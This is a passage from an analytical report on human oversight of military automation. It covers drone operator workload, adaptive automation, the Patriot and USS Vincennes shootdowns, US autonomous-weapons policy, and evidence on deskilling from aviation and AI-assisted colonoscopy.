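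A fighter pilot also has less time to supervise drones than the dedicated operators in most experiments. If each drone takes 10% of a person's time, as in the earlier queueing example, a dedicated operator reaches 70% utilisation with seven drones, but a pilot who spends half the time flying and fighting reaches it with two. The real shares of time taken by each drone and by flying and fighting are unknown, and better software could reduce both.

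Surges in workload are a greater worry than the average load. The queueing formulas for fan-out assume that drones need help at unrelated moments, but a missile attack threatens the pilot's own aircraft and the drones together. The drones may need new orders in the same few seconds that the pilot needs to survive. A test with one drone in peaceful airspace provides little evidence of how a pilot would cope with such an attack, as does a simulator test with many drones per pilot unless the scenario includes one.

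### Automation that takes over under load

Adaptive automation takes over some of the operator's tasks when workload rises and gives them back when it falls. This is meant to keep operators in practice and informed when they have time, and to help them when they don't.

In 2009 Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser tested software that identified targets for people supervising simulated air and ground vehicles. In one condition, the software started helping only when participants began to miss changes on the display. Participants noticed more changes and reported less workload with this arrangement than with help that was always on, and either kind of help was better than none. This suggests that the timing of help matters as well as the amount.

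The US Air Force's research laboratory has sponsored a version for analysts who watch several video feeds. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes an "Autonomous Manager" that moves tasks between the analyst and software based on the analyst's performance and physical signs of workload. The developers tested its decisions in many simulated scenarios, but not on people. Simulation is an inexpensive way to find bad rules, but it cannot show how analysts react when a task disappears from their screen or comes back.

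That reaction may be the main drawback of adaptive automation. An operator who is about to redirect a drone may find that the software has already done so, and may need a few seconds to work out why. Worse, the operator and the software could each leave the drone to the other. The operator also loses track of the drone while the software controls it, so each time control returns, the operator has a new task to understand from scratch.

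The software also needs a rule for when to return tasks to the operator. Suppose it takes over target identification when a workload score passes 60 and returns it when the score drops below 60. The returned task pushes the score back up, and control may switch back and forth every few seconds. Returning the task only below 40 would prevent this, but would leave the operator uninvolved in identification for longer. If Hunt and colleagues are right that effort stays high after small reductions in task load, software that only counts active drones will tend to return tasks too early.

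Workload scores can also be wrong. If stress inflates them, as it seems to have done in OFFSET, the software might take tasks away from a tense commander who was coping well.

Operators can avoid surprises by deciding when to hand over a task, as they do when they call a play. But this gives the busiest person one more decision to make. A reasonable compromise is to agree on the rules before the mission, for example that the software will take over fuel and routing whenever a missile warning sounds. The pilot then knows what will change and when, and the software doesn't need to estimate anyone's workload. The choice of tasks matters a good deal, because handing over fuel checks during an attack is much less risky than handing over the decision about what to shoot.

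### Prompts based on gaze

Prompts only show operators where to look, and the operators still do the work. Jei and colleagues' prompts depended on where the students were looking, unlike the chimes in Mkrtchyan and colleagues' experiment.

Each student commanded a convoy through hostile territory while three drones, controlled by simulated operators, scouted ahead. A message or a flashing box appeared if a drone was lost or the convoy entered a missile's range and the student didn't look at the relevant part of the main display within three seconds. Each student did one run with these prompts and one without. The score combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), the time taken (35%) and the reporting of late strikes (15%).

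Scores were higher with the prompts overall, but the gain depended heavily on the order of the runs. Students who did the unaided run first improved greatly when they got the prompts, while those who had the prompts first scored about the same in both runs. Practice alone cannot explain this, because the second group would then have done better on its unaided run. The results fit if prompts and practice each helped by a similar amount, since the first group had both benefits on its second run, while the second group gained practice but lost the prompts.

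It is less clear how the prompts helped. They did not significantly speed up decisions after interruptions, and 88% of the students said they hadn't noticed them. Jei and colleagues suggest that people can use information without being aware of it. A few students did remember the messages, and one said that seeing a drone reported as destroyed had helped them move the others in time. With so few participants, some of the improvement could also be due to chance.

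The experiment also doesn't show that eye tracking was necessary, because it compared the prompts only with no prompts, not with the same messages shown regardless of where the student was looking. A gaze tracker can detect that someone's eyes rested on a warning, but not whether the person understood it, and a commander who has turned to another display won't see a visual prompt on the main one.

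More prompts would not necessarily be better. Jei and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison of two aids for studying military images. One highlighted every person and vehicle, and the other highlighted only what was most relevant, including less obvious items such as gas canisters. People identified the important elements better with fewer highlights. Showing fewer highlights helps only if the software can identify what is relevant, so this approach has the same difficulties as alert filters.

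### Prompts through touch

A pilot's eyes and ears are already busy, so designers have also tried conveying information through touch. The reasoning comes from Christopher Wickens's theory that tasks interfere less when they use different senses. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of many experiments in which adding touch improved performance, most of all under high workload.

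Wang and colleagues gave 18 people a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Participants monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. A vibration on the back showed each vehicle's direction. For the drone, a second vibration on the chest or abdomen showed whether the approaching vehicle was above or below. Participants used camera views alone, the vest alone with the screens off, or both together, and then rated their awareness and workload.

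| Average rating | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Awareness was significantly higher with the vest, whether or not the cameras were used, and workload did not change significantly. Monitoring the drone was harder than monitoring the car, which is expected because threats to a drone can come from above and below.

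These ratings need careful interpretation, because people felt more aware with the screens off than with the cameras on, even though they could not have known more about their surroundings in general. They probably felt sure of the one thing the vest indicated, the location of threats. Wang and colleagues note earlier evidence that this kind of questionnaire is more closely associated with confidence than with accurate knowledge. A pilot who feels fully informed by a vest might look outside less, which would be dangerous if the vest missed a threat.

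The vest can also convey only a limited range of information. In pilot tests, sweeping vibrations worked for a single hazard but confused people when there were several, so the researchers changed to simple taps. Jei and colleagues cite other work in which people misread the location or meaning of touch cues. Participants in the vest experiment monitored one vehicle, had no time limit and took no action. A pilot with five drones would need to know which drone was in danger as well as where the danger was, and a few taps on the back may not convey both.

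### Spreading the work out

Adaptive automation and prompts help people get through a surge, but better scheduling can prevent some surges. In the worked example, spreading the same 16 problems evenly cut the work by four minutes an hour and eliminated the waiting. An operator could get part of this benefit by launching four drones five minutes apart, so that they don't all run low on fuel at the same time, or by having software hold routine requests until an urgent one is finished.

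Hunt and colleagues likewise advise adding drones to the group in small steps where possible. This precaution would take little effort, although their evidence for it is thin.

Scheduling aids can backfire, however, as the timeline that suggested changes did in Cummings and Mitchell's study. An aid that quietly delays routine requests may work better than one that prompts the operator to plan, but it must correctly identify which requests can wait. A low-fuel warning, for example, stops being routine when the drone has just enough fuel left to get home.

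Commanders cannot control when an enemy attacks, but they can leave spare capacity by setting the number of drones for the worst few minutes an operator is likely to face instead of the average hour. A fighter pilot who could manage five drones in a quiet simulation, for example, might be given two. The force then gets less from each operator, and operators are more likely to be bored in quiet hours.

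## Taking back control when automation is wrong

An operator with time to spare can still fail to correct a machine, because any of four steps can go wrong. The operator has to notice a problem, work out what it is, choose a response, and act in time. Suppose someone types one wrong digit into a drone's route and the drone turns towards a border. The operator may be looking at another drone and miss the turn. An operator who sees it still has to work out whether the drone is avoiding bad weather, following someone else's order or making a mistake. The operator then has to choose between a new route and manual control, and send the command before the drone crosses the border.

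An operator who gets each of the four steps right nine times in ten will get all four right only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Taking 4 seconds to notice, 6 to understand, 3 to choose and 2 to act would also use up Patriot's 15-second veto window, leaving no time to call and check. These times may be too short, since busy student pilots with a false-alarm-prone aid took 23 seconds to respond to a gauge failure.

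Understanding the problem can be the hardest step when nothing has broken. Mica Endsley, the engineer who defined situation awareness, gave the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at a typical approach speed. If so, the autopilot flew the descent the crew had entered, and there was no fault to set off an alarm.

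### The out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem is slow or poor intervention by someone who has lost track of what the automation is doing. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-loop performance problems and the use of intermediate levels of automation*, count supervisory control itself as a form of out-of-the-loop performance, so on their view every supervisory operator is at some risk.

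The classic experiment is by Endsley and Esin Kiris, who published it in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. The help came at five levels:

- none
- advice only
- a system that acted if the participant agreed
- a system that acted unless the participant objected
- a system that decided everything

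When the expert system failed and participants had to decide for themselves, those who had used full automation took longer than those who had worked by hand. Slower decisions tended to accompany lower situation awareness. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Participants who had used automation still knew the basic facts on the display, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was participants' shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

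This result is a problem for designers because the participants were watching the right things, so better displays or more frequent reminders to look might not have helped them much. But choosing a route for a simulated car is very different from air defence, and the experiment measured how long decisions were delayed, not the harm such a delay would cause.

### Whether better automation makes takeovers worse

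In a 2017 review of automation research, Endsley extended the argument into what she called the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. Operators trust reliable automation, so they check it less. They also see fewer failures. An operator who works 1,000 hours a year sees 50 failures a year if the system fails every 20 hours, but only one every two years if it fails every 2,000 hours.

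Despite the conundrum, better automation can still reduce accidents, because fewer errors can outweigh less checking, as with the more accurate filter and its trusting operator. If engineers cut a system's errors to a tenth and its operators then catch none, uncaught errors increase only if operators had been catching more than 90% of them before. Endsley's argument is therefore mainly a warning against relying on the operator as a backup for a very reliable system.

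Experiments partly support the argument. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. The harm was most marked when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

Some automation helps awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task at different levels of automation. When the computer selected the option, participants had higher situation awareness and lower workload. When the computer carried out the actions, they performed better in normal conditions but recovered worse from failures. In Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser's study, software that identified targets also helped people notice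 more changes elsewhere on the display, presumably by freeing their attention.

Jamieson and Skraaning found no trade-off between routine performance and recovery among professional nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator. Experience may protect operators, or the effect may depend on simple laboratory tasks in which one program does nearly the whole job. The 1999 experiment also conflicts with the 2014 analysis on whether letting a computer select actions is harmful. There is fairly good evidence that handing over a whole task makes recovery harder, but it doesn't settle which part a person should keep.

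### The two Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. John Hawley describes both cases in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He is an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years and led the Army's study of the human causes.

The problem began with the design of Patriot's automatic mode, which used logic adapted from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot works in lower airspace that is full of friendly aircraft. Hawley's team found that the automatic mode handled ambiguous tracks badly, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use it. The 1991 Gulf War changed this, because ballistic missile attacks left too little time for manual engagements. The Army came out of the war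 trusting the automatic mode, and then reduced its crews' experience and training.

A Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22–23 March 2003, as it returned from a mission. The Patriot system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the missile symbol, apparently heading for them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and both men in the Tornado died.

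The board found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another unit and lacked the wider air picture. Their training had focused on reacting quickly and trusting the system, and had taught them little about spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's path changed.

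Commanders responded by having batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before any engagement.

On 2 April the safeguard contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The ballistic missile did not exist, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

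The two crews failed at different steps. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track but had little way to find out that its classification was wrong. In the White shootdown, the tactical director was being cautious but misunderstood what the system would do next, and gave an order that would have been harmless in another mode. A similar error is suspected at Strasbourg. Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have saved White, because the batteries were already restricted that way.

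### What the inquiries concluded

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. In his view, both crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and the crew that shot down the F/A-18 may not have known at the time that they had hit an aircraft. The board also criticised training that relied on "rote drills" over critical thinking, which seems a better explanation than one officer's lapse.

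The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles there, amid about 41,000 coalition flights, and mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft. That is a false-alarm rate of only about 1 in 20,000 flights, though many of those flights never came near a battery. But real missiles were so rare that the two mistakes made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. The board's task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

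The general who asked for Hawley's study had described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley blames the Army for naively trusting the system, preparing crews poorly and failing to see that supervising a nearly autonomous weapon differs from operating one by hand. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

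Hawley's judgement carries weight because he put his warnings in writing in 1992, in an early version of *The Human Side of Automation*. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley claims only that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make, but not when or how often.

The Army has since added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still changed jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

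### The USS Vincennes

A crew with correct data can still make the wrong decision. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

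The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. Aegis recordings showed an aircraft climbing at an airliner's speed and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported a military code, and then that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, the crew seem to have interpreted later information to fit that identification.

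The Aegis interface made it easier to mistake a climbing aircraft for a descending one. It showed altitude as a number on a small display, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The system had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Later analysts suggested that someone asked about the old number and received correct data for the US aircraft instead of the airliner.

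The crew of the *Vincennes* had control of the weapon, and more time than either Patriot crew probably had. If Aegis had classified the aircraft on its own and the crew had accepted the result, the passengers might have lived. Human control must therefore mean more than the ability to overrule the machine, because a person may overrule it wrongly.

The Navy already has pilots leave control to the automation in one routine case. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots monitor a catapult launch from a carrier but keep their hands off the stick, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. This works because catapult launches vary little and engineers can test them thoroughly. Encounters with unidentified aircraft in a war zone vary much more and can't be tested as thoroughly.

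### How Patriot and Aegis crews work differently

In 2024 Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared Patriot with Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report treats the two systems as similar technologies in organisations with different habits. The Army's doctrine and training encouraged Patriot crews to let the system work automatically and to trust it. The Navy, partly because of the *Vincennes*, put more emphasis on crews understanding Aegis and on the captain's responsibility for how it is set up.

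Aegis crews can write rules, called doctrine statements, that set in advance which kinds of track the system may engage and how much it may do without the crew. A captain might allow automatic fire only at fast, low objects coming from one direction, and require approval for everything else. In Sheridan's terms, this moves much of the supervisor's work from intervening to planning and teaching. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence an engagement once it began.

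Writing the rules should also help with the out-of-the-loop problem, since an officer who has decided how the system will treat a track is less likely to be surprised by what the system does. But the officer has to foresee the situation, and a rule written in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon if a friendly squadron has changed its route home.

The comparison is plausible but can't show that doctrine caused the difference in results. Ships and land batteries have different crews, threats and airspace, and both systems have made too few engagements to compare their error rates fairly. A month after the report appeared, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. Lessons from either system may also not apply to newer ones. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one type of military AI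 does not always hold for another.

### When a veto is real control

A veto gives an operator real control only under certain conditions, and the shootdowns suggest four.

| Condition | The veto is real if | The veto is nominal if |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The operator can complete all four steps before the weapon fires | The window closes while the operator is still working out what the track is |
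| Independent information | The operator can check the classification against a different source | Every display repeats the same classification |
| Authority | The operator may stop the engagement without asking, and superiors accept some mistaken vetoes | The operator expects punishment for hesitating |
| Workable alternative | The operator can delay, move, warn or use another weapon | The only alternative is to risk being hit |

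The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but little independent information, and waiting would have meant risking their lives on the chance that the system was wrong. The captain of the *Vincennes* had better information, but it did not reach him in a usable form. Information helps only if the person deciding can find and understand it in time.

Operators can also lose some authority without any change in the rules. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that operators keep the formal power to decide, but the pace of operations gives them less time to think and AI narrows their options by ranking and framing the information. Although the paper offers no measurements, its argument fits cases where an alert filter removes most of the evidence before a person sees it.

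These conditions can conflict. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This gave humans firm control over every launch, but according to Hawley it also took Patriot out of combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew could get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

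Armed forces could check whether a crew's veto works by inserting false tracks into exercises without warning and counting how many the crew stops. They would learn more from this than from counting vetoes in normal operations, where a crew that never objects might have a perfect system or might not be checking. But the test needs many trials, because a crew that stops all 20 false tracks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Crews may also be more alert in an exercise than late in a long, quiet day.

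### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or request further input from the operator.

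The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, set a minimum time for a decision, or require a second source of information. Annett and Giordano overstate its requirements when they describe it as mandating human involvement in all engagements. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An exception covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, in which too many weapons arrive at once for the defender to handle. Patriot seems to fit this description when it protects a base. These weapons must still meet the standards for testing and human judgement, but they don't need the extra approval, even though their operators have the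 least time to intervene.

The military reason for the exception is that requiring approval can leave people undefended. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator takes 10 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only six. Hawley, despite his criticisms, supports near-autonomous operation in such attacks. He warns that crews who trust the automation too little can also fail, by holding it back when it is needed. The argument for near-autonomous operation is strongest where nearly everything approaching is hostile, and much weaker in airspace like Iraq's in 2003, where friendly flights outnumbered missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

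US officials also defend the vague word "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that they said in 2016 that the word was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the setting. A single rule would probably suit neither a ship facing missiles nor a drone hunting vehicles.

Critics reply that a flexible standard is hard to enforce. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity of the 2012 version, which used the same phrase. Hawley's experience supports them. Air-defence systems had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined it, and he found that officials considered it met if there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls. But clearer rules would not be enough if programmes ignored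 them. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It also calls for controllable AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. This definition covers the operator's ability to act, but not how much time the operator has or what the operator knows.

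A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit the judgement of commanders and operators. His office (2026) says he also asked how the new version would prevent friendly-fire incidents. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. That would make the phrase harder for the Pentagon to drop but would not clarify what it means. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December.

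## How supervision erodes skill

Rules that require human judgement work only if operators keep the skill to exercise it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they may lose it. Automation takes over the ordinary work that keeps people able to handle abnormal conditions. The better the automation, the less practice operators get, and the less ready they are on the rare occasions when it fails. Their work is also likely to be harder than usual then, because something out of the ordinary has gone wrong.

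Suppose an analyst searched raw drone video for five years, then spent three years only judging alerts after the unit installed a filter. The enemy starts hiding its missile launchers under a new kind of netting, the filter stops recognising them, and the analyst has to search the raw video again. The analyst may be worse at finding a launcher than three years ago, even with a perfect understanding of the situation. This differs from the out-of-the-loop problem, which a good briefing could solve.

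Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which is awkward for anyone who buys automation to save on people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sums up the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer" and extends it to AI agents, which are software that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction.

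### Losing a skill and never learning it

The analyst in the example can lose a skill that a recruit who joins after the filter arrives may never acquire. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the work by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. NASA slides on airline accidents similarly distinguish skills that have faded from skills that pilots never really learned.

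A refresher course may be enough for the analyst, but the recruit needs the whole course. Recruits' lack of skill may also take years to show. For some years after installing a filter, a unit still employs people who used to do the job by hand, so its performance without the filter may look fine. That performance could then drop quickly as they retire or change posts, even if no individual has lost any skill.

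Evidence on whether automation stops people from learning is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI on unfamiliar tasks may never develop the knowledge they need to take over. But *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Still, it shows that training with automation does not always make people learn less.

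### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2013 that armed forces could also lose moral skill, because ethical judgement needs practice like other skills. A soldier has to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it, decide, and act on the decision. If software takes over much of this, soldiers may get worse at it, and they will still face cases where the software gives bad guidance or none.

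This argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the loss of skill. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a related experiment on whether soldiers defer to software in the first place. In the experiment, 81 trainee officers in Australia each watched 12 video clips and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels that imitated AI object recognition, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the officers chose correctly.

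If officers do ignore such labels, they still practise making the decision themselves. But the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The study also used only a dozen clips of about 20 seconds, so it couldn't test how officers would respond after a year of labels that were nearly always right.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

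Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, which makes them a useful comparison for drone operators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, removing the automation in stages. They first turned off the autopilot, so the pilots steered by hand but still followed the computer's directions. Then they turned off the directions, and finally all the aids, so the pilots had to use basic instruments to work out where they were and where to go next.

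The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of their position was "flat-out intellectual work". The study concludes that whether pilots keep these mental skills may depend on how engaged they stay while the automation flies.

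This design can show which skills were weak on the day of the test, but not that automation weakened them, because the researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that had always flown by hand. Navigating without a map may be harder than holding a course, and the pilots might have made similar mistakes at the start of their careers.

Other evidence partly fills the gap. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 analysis of many studies, which found that unused skills fade faster when they depend on thinking or accuracy than when they are physical. This supports Casner's result. The paper also cites a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted the quality of a hand-flown approach better than total flying experience did. That suggests hand-flying also fades, at least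 when the task demands precision.

For drone operators, losing the mental picture is probably a greater worry than losing the skill of steering by hand, which many of them never do. Any operator may one day have to work out where four drones are after the map freezes.

### Detection in colonoscopies without AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling by AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches live video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen, much as an alert filter marks vehicles. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used the system on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without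 it.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice.

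The study shows that unaided detection fell after AI was introduced, but not that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain that this extra work could explain the result. Doctors in a hurry may miss growths that they still have the skill to recognise.

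Two details in the data strengthen the doubt. The fall was concentrated among five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate of the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. An unusually high rate tends to come down by itself at the next measurement, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the centres that started highest. Colonoscopies done with AI also had a detection rate of only 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. AI raised detection in many randomised trials, so either the patients or working conditions had changed, or the doctors were contributing less even with the AI on.

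A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
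| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. But the experienced doctors had gained nothing from it, perhaps because they mostly ignored it, in which case they had no reason to lose skill. Their result is also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

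*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a three-year Japanese study that also found no decline in doctors' performance when they did colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial notes that the study took place at a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss could therefore be a temporary drop in effort that disappears when people know they no longer have AI to rely on. Budzyń and colleagues also describe the loss partly as doctors becoming less motivated and focused. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, rates the Polish finding as a signal that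 needs testing, not a demonstrated effect.

A temporary drop in performance would still matter in war, since a military filter is most likely to fail while people are using it. Operators who have lost skill need practice, but if they have only relaxed, telling them promptly that the filter is down may be enough.

### The missing military studies

No published long-term study appears to have measured whether military operators lose unaided skill while supervising automation. Experiments such as the one at West Point measure how people respond to AI advice within minutes. The Patriot shootdowns show what poorly prepared crews can do, but those crews may never have learned the skills they lacked.

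The gap may reflect a lack of interest in measuring the problem. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users of AI sharp or monitoring the effects on them. A former senior official who had worked on AI in combat said this might be because of the speed of deployment. Most of the research cited in the article concerns civilians using chatbots, a very different task from judging radar tracks.

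Military writers have mostly relied on argument. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders learn through practice to grasp a whole situation quickly, and that AI erodes both the development and the use of this intuition. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz considered this ability essential. The claim about AI follows naturally from Bainbridge, but it would be hard to test because nobody has a good measure of a commander's intuition.

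Detection skill would be easier to study. Gan and Gan propose giving a new checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing everyone's unaided skill. If scores fall in each team after it gets the tool, but not in teams still waiting, the tool is probably responsible. Armed forces rarely equip every unit at once, so they could run such a study by randomising the order of delivery.

### Probasco's warning and the reply to it

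In a *Foreign Affairs* essay published on 20 August 2026, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examines how growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and human judgement as the Pentagon builds it into operations and training. CSET announced the essay on its page *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026). Probasco's warning is more credible because she has also documented what the technology can do, including the comparison of Maven's 20-person targeting cell with one of 2,000.

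That comparison suggests one way an armed force could lose its skill. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, most of the junior posts in which people learned the work disappear. The 20 may be excellent, having learned in the old system, but it is much less clear where their successors will learn.

Supporters of automation can reply that supervision is a new skill that armed forces can teach like any other. Kahn describes a similar hope, that AI will let military users spend more time on higher-level work, but qualifies it with "in a perfect world". The reply is partly right, because setting a threshold, spotting a faulty filter and dividing attention among four drones are skills that an analyst of raw video never needed. Drzymala and colleagues' list of six skills for Patriot crews is a start on a syllabus.

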